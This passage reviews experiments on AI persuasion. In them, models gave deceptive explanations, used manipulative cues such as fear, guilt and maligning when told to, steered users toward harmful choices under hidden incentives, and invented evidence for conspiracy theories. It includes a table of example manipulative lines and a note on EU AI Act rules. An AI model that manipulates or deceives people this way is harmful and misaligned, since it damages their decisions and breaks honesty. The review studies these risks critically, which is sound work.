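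Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. Chen and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of emotions and found eight significant differences, when chance alone would probably have produced one. Different feelings therefore probably go with different levels of accuracy, but emotion in general does not seem to be the problem, since readers who felt anger or enjoyment did at least as well as those who felt nothing.

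### Wrong verdicts with reasons attached

The other experiment measured belief directly and included true statements as well as false ones. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people for *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. About half judged news headlines and the rest trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's feedback on each, and could then change the rating.

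About half of the feedback was wrong, but participants only learned this at the end. Some saw only a verdict ("This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE"), while others also saw an explanation, so comparing the groups shows the effect of the explanation.

The explanations came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", depending on which verdict they wanted explained. For each of 28 headlines, they chose one explanation for the correct verdict, which they call honest, and one for the wrong verdict, which they call deceptive. These labels describe whether the verdict is correct, not any intention of the model.

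Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues later published the findings on headlines, based on 11,780 judgements by 589 people, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). The following average ratings after feedback were calculated from the regression in the preprint.

| | Correct verdict | Correct verdict with explanation | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with explanation |
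|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

The verdict alone accounted for most of the change in belief. Compared with a correct verdict, a wrong one lowered belief in true headlines by one point and raised belief in false ones by 0.7. Adding an explanation moved each rating another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. This added effect was modest, but it was enough to make people who read deceptive explanations believe the false headlines more than the true ones.

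In their text, Danry and colleagues describe much larger falls for true headlines, of 1.72 from the wrong verdict and a further 0.72 from the explanation. These numbers are interaction terms, which measure how far the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. The effects on true headlines are about 1.0 and 0.25.

The study's best-known claim, that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, also needs qualifying. Deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.40 points further on true headlines and 0.29 points further on false ones, but they had more room to do so. Someone who has already rated a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. The result shows that people can be talked out of a correct belief, which is worrying,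 but not that a falsehood is more convincing than the truth when both have equal room to move ratings.

The explanations made no detectable difference on trivia. A wrong verdict without an explanation already moved ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points, more than it did for headlines, so an explanation may have had little left to add. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and don't need a reason to change their minds. The published version leaves trivia out of its main results, so someone who reads only that version could easily think the effect of explanations is more general than it is.

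### Invalid arguments and false premises

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises. Danry and colleagues treat an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true even if the verdict were false.

One of the trivia statements was that "What Do You Mean" was Justin Bieber's first UK number one, which is true. GPT-3 generated an explanation that this was false because the song was his 23rd UK top 40 hit. The explanation is invalid because a singer can have 22 top 40 hits before his first number one, and a reader can notice this without knowing anything about Bieber.

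Another statement was that the black box in a plane is black. GPT-3's explanation was that the box has a coat of corrosion-proof paint known as matte black. The argument is valid, since a box painted matte black would be black. But the premise is false, because manufacturers paint black boxes bright orange so that searchers can find them after a crash. No reader, however good at logic, will find the error unless she knows or looks up the colour.

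Danry and colleagues sorted their explanations into valid and invalid ones by breaking each into premises and conclusions. Invalid deceptive explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). After accounting for the other terms in the regression, belief was about a quarter of a point lower. They found no significant difference for true headlines or for trivia. They conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments could make them more resistant, although they did not train anyone.

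The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the thousands of ratings. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false. Four of these came with a valid deceptive explanation and seven with an invalid one, according to the list of materials in the preprint. Each headline had just one deceptive explanation, so the difference may come from the headlines rather than the logic of the explanations. For example, "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" had an invalid explanation, while the headline about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and delete it had a valid one. More people would probably believe the Musk headline, whatever explanation came with it.

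The paper is also inconsistent about which ratings it analyzed. According to the text, the analysis included only people who saw explanations, which would leave about 6,000 ratings, but the table lists all 11,780. If the table is right, about half the ratings came from people who never read the explanations whose logic was supposed to matter.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The explanation for the Musk headline mentions an offer to buy Facebook but not deleting it. Another false headline claimed that Putin had bombed a villa owned by Biden. The explanation was that bombs had hit a highway near a village where Biden had a villa, which does not show that any hit the villa. Danry and colleagues counted both explanations as valid, so in practice they may have used "valid" to mean something closer to "sounds relevant".

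A further analysis points the same way. The researchers asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to estimate how likely the public would be to see each explanation as support for the verdict. Explanations with higher estimates increased belief in false headlines more. GPT-4's estimates of how true the premises would seem made no significant difference. The result is only suggestive because a language model estimated what people would think, but it is consistent with readers judging whether a reason looks relevant and rarely asking whether it is true. A better test of validity would randomly assign people either a valid or an invalid explanation for the same headline.

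### Who was misled

Participants also answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to question the first answer that comes to mind. For example, if a book and a pen cost £11 together, and the book costs £10 more than the pen, how much does the pen cost? Most people think of £1, but the answer is 50p. In earlier research, people who did well on such questions were better at recognising fake news. Danry and colleagues found no significant sign that a high score protected people from wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. But three questions are a crude measure, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

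In the study by Danry and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were misled more by its wrong verdicts. For each standard deviation of additional trust, they rated false headlines about 0.35 points higher after a wrong verdict. This figure was about the same whether or not they saw an explanation, which fits the paper's report that trust did not alter the extra effect of explanations. People with less trust were misled less, but they also gained slightly less from correct verdicts on true headlines. Participants answered the trust questions at the end, so some may have said that they trusted the system because it had already persuaded them.

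People who considered themselves knowledgeable were only slightly better protected against wrong verdicts on false headlines. When the verdict came without an explanation, belief in the headline was about 0.16 points lower for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. With an explanation, the difference was about 0.05 points. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may make such people more susceptible. The numbers fit a milder reading, that an explanation removes most of the small protection associated with self-rated knowledge.

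### The limits of checking the logic

In both experiments, readers seem to have given less weight to arguments whose flaws they could see. This is encouraging, though neither experiment shows that noticing the flaw caused the disbelief. A manipulator could still hide the flaw or make a valid argument from false premises.

Hiding the flaw had very little effect in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, wrong verdicts shifted people's ratings by about a point out of five, even without a reason. The two results are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues compared versions of textbook arguments that hardly anyone believed, while Danry and colleagues compared opposite verdicts on news that most participants could not check during the task. Still, the results suggest that false information from an authoritative-looking source is more dangerous than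 bad logic in emotional language.

Spotting invalid reasoning would not have helped participants tell honest explanations for headlines from deceptive ones, because about half of each kind were invalid. A participant who rejected the verdict of every invalid explanation would have rejected correct and incorrect verdicts about equally often. The researchers balanced their materials this way on purpose, and outside the laboratory invalid reasoning may well be a warning sign.

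Strict validity is also the wrong standard for most everyday reasoning. One false headline stated that people vaccinated against Covid can "shed" spike proteins and harm the unvaccinated. The honest explanation was that Pfizer and the US Food and Drug Administration knew of no such case. Danry and colleagues correctly marked this as invalid, since a case could occur without either of them knowing about it, but it is still a decent reason to doubt the headline. People taught to dismiss every invalid argument would dismiss reasons like this one, so training in reasoning has to cover how strongly evidence supports a conclusion as well as whether the evidence proves it.

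The results probably overstate how much people notice in ordinary reading. Both research teams asked participants to judge every item, and Chen and colleagues also gave them a list of possible mistakes. Someone scrolling through comments has no such list and little reason to stop and judge each one. Real arguments also tend to be longer than a sentence or two, and they mix good reasons with bad ones.

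GPT-3's explanations often missed the point in ways that an attentive reader could catch, as in the example about Bieber's 23rd hit. Danry and colleagues expect more advanced models to produce more persuasive deceptive explanations when someone gets around their safeguards. If those models also make fewer logical errors, readers will have fewer flaws to notice, and spotting deception will depend more on whether they check the facts.

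## Models told to manipulate people's decisions

Unlike the participants who read GPT-3's explanations, people talking to a chatbot can argue back. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. They wanted to know how often a model uses manipulative tactics in conversation, and whether people then change their minds or act differently.

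### Three subjects and three conditions

Each experiment covered one subject in one country. For public policy, participants considered a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition or, in India, a cash payment to replace farm subsidies. For finance, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the United States) between two fictional funds, one steady and one riskier. For health, they said which of two fictional food supplements they preferred, the more effective one or the one with less risk of side effects.

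Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards that argued for one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal. In half of these conversations, Gemini's instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, the instructions named no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

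The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided text, but not how people would have decided if they had been given a balanced account.

When the cards or the model opposed a participant's first opinion, the researchers checked whether the person crossed the midpoint of the scale, which they called a flip. When the cards or the model supported that opinion, or the person had started at exactly 50, the researchers checked whether the opinion had strengthened by at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. These cut-offs are rather crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 45 isn't counted at all.

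Participants also had two chances to act in each task. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance task, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra dollar on their chosen investments. In the health task, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had staged all of this and told participants so afterwards.

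Some of these actions are weak evidence of manipulation. A cautious person might ask for a professional adviser after hearing a chatbot's advice. The extra dollar went into the participant's chosen mix of funds, which was not necessarily the one the model had recommended.

### How often the model used manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight manipulative cues. The examples below imagine a model arguing for police use of facial recognition.

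| Cue | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one | Without this, no station in the country will be safe |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel that they have done wrong, or would by not acting | Could you live with yourself if a missing child was never found? |
| Othering and maligning | Attributes bad qualities to another group, or blames it unfairly | Only people with something to hide are against it |
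| Social conformity pressure | Pushes the person to fall in with a group | Everyone else in your town supports it |
| False urgency or scarcity | Claims that time or supply is running out | It will be too late unless you decide today |
| False promises | Offers a reward that it cannot deliver | Sign, and nobody will ever burgle your street again |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in other people, institutions or the news | The papers will never tell you the truth about this |
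| Doubt in one's perception | Undermines trust in the person's own memory or judgement | You are too upset to see this clearly |

The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. In those, 30.3% of Gemini's responses contained at least one cue when its instructions called for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. The most common cues were fear, maligning and guilt.

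The 8.8% is arguably the more important figure, because a company that tells a chatbot to sell something may never think of its instructions as manipulative. A persuasive goal alone seems to bring out some of the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which another model played the participant. In these, Gemini used cues in 64.5% of responses when told to manipulate, 22.3% when given only a persuasive goal, and 1.9% when told to help the person decide.

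A language model did the counting. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of borderline responses it agreed with the labels from two human readers only 57% of the time. Its agreement with experts was also weak. The percentages are therefore rough, though errors of this kind would not easily produce a threefold difference between two sets of conversations judged by the same model.

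### How often people changed their minds

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the finance task, 316 people strengthened their view after talking to the model with manipulative instructions and 328 did not. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{316/328}{99/489} = 4.76$$

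An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The share of people who strengthened their view rose from 17% to 49%, so they were just under three times as likely to do so, even though the odds ratio is 4.76. The table gives the shares, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix, and the odds ratios relative to the cards, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
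|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
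| Finance: view flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: view flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
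| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. But much of this ranking comes from the cards. The finance cards presented the views of investment analysts and strengthened hardly anyone's opinion, whereas the health cards presented reviews from a supposed focus group and worked very well. With manipulative instructions, the model strengthened views less often in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). Finance ranks far ahead only when the model's results are divided by those for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern. Flips are a partial exception, because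 the model itself produced more of them in finance than in policy or health.

The effects on behaviour were smaller than those on belief. People signed more petitions and staked their bonus more often, but neither version of the model significantly increased donations, paid trials or requests for an adviser.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. The reason is unclear because the Indian participants discussed different proposals and the researchers had adapted the funds and bonuses to each country.

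### What the instructions to manipulate added

In the policy task, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues but made no statistically significant difference to any outcome. In finance and health, they significantly raised the share of people who strengthened their view, from 42% to 49% and from 50% to 59% respectively. They also significantly raised the share who flipped in health, from 41% to 55%. Across the twelve outcomes, the model with manipulative instructions never did worse than the one with only a goal.

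Nobody counted manipulative cues in the health conversations, so the cues may not explain the gains there. The instructions may have improved the conversations in other ways. On a five-point scale, health participants rated the model given only a goal lower for knowledge than the model given manipulative instructions (2.78 versus 3.32) and higher for repeating itself (4.25 versus 3.98). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics made it stick closely to its script. If so, people may have been responding to livelier conversations rather than to manipulative cues.

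In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model was promoting when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it had maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary for the public, King (2026) of Google DeepMind writes that the results suggest some tactics may be more likely to cause harm, but that this needs further research.

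That caution is justified. The model chose when to use each cue, so it may have turned to fear and guilt after gentler arguments had failed. The participants' resistance would then have led to the tactics, much as patients on the strongest drugs may recover less often because they were sicker to begin with. Finding someone to blame is also easier for some proposals than for others, so maligning may appear to work because the model used it more on topics where people were easier to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

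### Agents with a hidden incentive

A smaller experiment with a different model had a similar result. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make three decisions each after talking to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The situations were hypothetical, and participants played a user whose needs the researchers had written.

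Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the user's budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that would eventually exceed it. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

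A neutral agent tried to help the user. A manipulative agent had instructions to steer the user covertly. It scored 100 points if the user settled on one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same incentive and a list of psychological strategies, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency. All three received the participant's personality traits from a questionnaire.

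| Share of decisions | Neutral agent | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The figures come from the results section. The abstract instead gives 35.8% for harmful financial shifts with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the first manipulative agent. Sabour and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it does not alter the conclusion.

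The "harmful shift" measure counts people who moved from one harmful option to another, though they may have been no worse off, but excludes people who picked a harmful option at the start and kept it. The neutral agent actively guided people towards good decisions, so part of the gap between the agents comes from the manipulated participants not getting that help.

The list of strategies had no detectable effect on people's decisions. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because the six groups averaged fewer than 120 decisions each, which makes it hard to rule out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Judging by people's ratings of the options, the strategies may have helped the models a little with purchases and hindered them with emotional problems.

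The strategies may also have made participants more likely to suspect the agent. Of those who discussed purchases, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive after talking to the agent with strategies, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only the incentive and none for the neutral agent. Each group had about 40 people, and the researchers had not asked directly about ulterior motives. Even so, most participants called the manipulative agents helpful. In policy conversations, Gemini was rated about equally helpful with and without instructions to manipulate, averaging 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5 respectively.

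### Whether the tactics matter

Sabour and colleagues' experiment compared manipulation with and without a supplied list of tactics. The simpler agent, which had no list, was still told to influence people covertly and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personalities, and GPT-4o could presumably use tactics such as guilt trips without being given a list. The two experiments therefore don't show that manipulative tactics are unimportant or that a model only needs a goal, though Sabour and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that hidden objectives alone are enough to influence decisions.

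Gemini also used some cues when it was given only a goal, so the policy task compared conversations with more cues to conversations with fewer. Most responses in both groups contained none, so even a fairly effective tactic would have changed the averages little. The flip rate was three percentage points higher with manipulative instructions (95% interval about −3 to 9), which doesn't rule out such a tactic.

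The eight cues also cover only part of what makes persuasion manipulative. Most of them work on emotions or social ties. None involves cherry-picking or an error of inference, such as ignoring a base rate or generalising from one case. A model that described only the three favourable studies of a supplement, in a calm and friendly tone, would have scored zero. The cards and both versions of Gemini all argued one side, so every condition included selective evidence and the experiment could not measure its effect. That effect may have been large, since other experiments have found that factual claims are a main source of AI's persuasive power.

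Pleasant tactics are mostly missing from the count as well. The most common tactic of the agent with the list of strategies was making people feel good, which appeared in 29.8% of its responses about purchases and 45.8% of those about emotional problems. Guilt trips appeared in 2.4% and 5.1%, respectively. If models left to choose their own methods use charm more often than threats, a count made up mostly of fear and guilt tactics will miss much of their manipulation.

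Finally, participants had little to lose. A person who gives away part of a $3 bonus after a guilt trip may not give away her savings, and false urgency may work better on someone who is about to miss a real deadline. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. A better test would assign individual tactics at random, keep the facts and the goal the same, and include some conversations without manipulation.

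### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to think a decision through, and in their view every attempt at manipulation involves it, even one that fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. A chatbot that frightens a man into buying insurance he needed anyway has done process harm but not outcome harm.

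Developers can count manipulative cues quickly before releasing a model, without putting anyone at risk. If the count predicted outcomes, it could replace experiments on people. The policy results suggest that it cannot replace them yet.

In the experiments with Gemini, Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm. But they randomly assigned the side that the model argued for, and each fund or supplement had advantages, so someone whom the model talked into the steadier fund may have made a good choice. Sabour and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by including harmful options, but every decision in their study was hypothetical.

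Under European law, whether AI manipulation is banned depends largely on its outcome. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all be met for the ban on manipulation to apply. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm requirement.

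A chatbot that used scare tactics in a third of its replies and cost its users a dollar each would therefore probably not break Article 5. It might if the same tactics were likely to cost people their savings, and regulators could act before the losses occurred. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* advises reading the bans narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. It also notes that a practice the Act permits may still be illegal under other EU law, including consumer protection law.

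Under the guidelines, companies that supply general-purpose chatbots should build in safeguards against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. It is less clear whether the bans apply when a business gives a chatbot an ordinary sales target and the model starts frightening customers without being told to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the bans, concludes that they can apply without any intention to manipulate. That reading fits the Act's words "objective, or the effect" better than "purposefully manipulative", and a court might have to decide which phrase matters more.

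Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, also focuses on outcomes. It now includes an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Researchers cannot ethically test for this directly, so they have to estimate the risk of serious losses from how people make decisions involving a few dollars.

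## AI arguing for false claims

The proposals, funds and supplements in the Gemini experiments all had some merit, so the results don't show whether an AI persuader does worse when it argues for a false claim. It might, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and a reader may notice when a false one contradicts something she knows. But a model that invents evidence can supply whatever fact the argument needs, and most readers cannot check it during a conversation.

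### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They then discussed the theory with a language model, typically sending it four or five messages, and rated their confidence again.

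The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they told the model it could invent evidence. Another model with web access fact-checked the theories and classed 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a false claim.

One participant gave a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o made up evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%, but most participants' confidence changed much less.

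| Model | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

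When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people, on average, about as far towards a theory as away from it. But in the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might be partly true, while arguments against it persuaded a smaller number to largely give it up.

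In the first two experiments, people misled by GPT-4o rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that told the truth, and no more biased. But Costello and colleagues also report a pooled analysis of all four experiments in which the model arguing against the theories received the better ratings. They don't explain the conflict, so it is unclear whether people rated the newer models as highly when those models argued for the theories.

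Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though about two-fifths of Claude's claims were false, compared with nearly nine-tenths of Gemini's. This is only weak evidence that false claims were not what made the arguments persuasive, because the two models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that the researchers tested alongside Claude, Gemini and Grok, argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused in 16%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. GPT-4o had complied 97% of the time, both with and without its standard safeguards. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three newer models did not resist it.

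### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began by setting out facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by between 7 and 8 points, 64% of its earlier effect.

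This experiment used a separately recruited sample, whose participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. A difference between the samples could therefore explain some of the change, but only if it affected just the arguments in favour of conspiracy theories.

A model can mislead people without telling many lies for a fact-checker to find. Even in the first two experiments, most of what the model said in support of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not far below the overall averages. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as the article on the food supplement did. These conversations may have concerned theories with more real facts to draw on, so the comparison doesn't prove that accurate claims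 mislead as well as false ones.

### Corrections and public posts

After the AI tried to convince them of a theory, participants learned that it might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals finished at 10%.

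The conditions for correcting people were very good: the correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims they had just read, and followed the researchers' admission that they had exposed people to falsehoods. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will probably have none of these advantages. The result shows that the new beliefs were easy to correct under these conditions, but it is little evidence of how often anyone would correct them.

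The fourth experiment also looked at what people would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, but nobody posted anything.

Arguments against the false theory clearly had more effect here than arguments for it. After arguments against it, the share of people who would probably post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory raised the share who would post in its favour by 9 points with Claude and Grok and by 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguments against theories shifted what people would post about three times as much as arguments for them.

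A plausible reason is that people risk their reputation when they share something false. Someone may privately go from 50% to 65% confident in a theory about the moon landing and still not want to defend it in front of colleagues. This reluctance would slow the spread of a falsehood from person to person, but it offers no protection against accounts like those on r/ChangeMyView, where the models posted directly.

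### Quizzes with paid persuaders

People who are unsure about a conspiracy theory may know few facts that would help them resist it. Quiz questions are a useful comparison because many people know some of the answers, and researchers can pay them for being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

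| | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Both Claude and human persuaders were about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. People working alone get about 30 out of 100 answers wrong. When arguing for the truth, Claude corrected about 12 of those 30 (41%). When arguing for falsehoods, it spoiled about 15 of the 70 right answers (22%), a slightly higher total because there were more right answers to change. For human persuaders, the rates were 26% and 11%. One likely reason for the truth's advantage is that many of the people who had a question right knew the answer, while many of those who had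 it wrong were guessing.

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers, though the human comparison data came from the first experiment.

Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question. The decline came from Claude's arguments for wrong answers. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they went along with Claude less often (60% of the time, down from 73%). Catching Claude in one falsehood apparently made people warier of its later arguments.

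### First and final questions

The first two experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) appear to show that an AI is more persuasive when it is right, but that this advantage fades. Students discussed five questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge with GPT-4.5. When the model disagreed with a student on the first question, it persuaded the student 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. By the final question, it was no more persuasive when it was right. In the first experiment, it succeeded on that question 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

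The study's design explains the change, which need not have anything to do with time. The students had already answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers based each student's first four conversations on the answers that student was surest about, with an average confidence above 90%. They based the final one on a question the student was very unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%.

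Data from all four of their experiments support this reading. Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of that advantage came from people whose first answer was right and who were hard to talk out of it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose first and final questions that people answered with similar confidence, about 90%. On the final question, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Human persuaders succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, so arguing for a falsehood seems to have handicapped people more than the model.

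Costello and colleagues selected people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues would expect the truth to have no advantage with such people. The quiz takers were often right on their own, and the truth did better with them. The three sets of results are therefore reasonably consistent. False claims are less persuasive when readers already know the facts well, but people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know. Readers' confidence is also an unreliable sign of how well they know the facts. Students were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45% of those high-confidence answers were wrong, although the researchers had deliberately picked questions that people tend to get wrong.

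Jones and colleagues also varied the model's record over the first four questions. Students who received the correct answer after each conversation learned to discount a model that was always wrong. In the third experiment, such a model talked 21% of them out of a correct answer on the final question, compared with 67% for a model that had always been right. Among students who did not receive the correct answers, the figures were 48% for the model that had always been wrong and 38% for the one that had always been right, and the difference was not significant.

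This result is more pessimistic than the quiz result, in which people grew warier on their own. The quiz takers may have been more attentive because Liu and colleagues, unlike Jones and colleagues, paid for correct answers. They also had ten questions instead of five to notice a pattern.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

None of this explains why people change their minds. In the largest experiments, the better supported explanation is that models persuade mainly by making a great many factual claims, rather than by triggering reasoning errors. Lessons about those errors should help if they are the main way AI persuades people.

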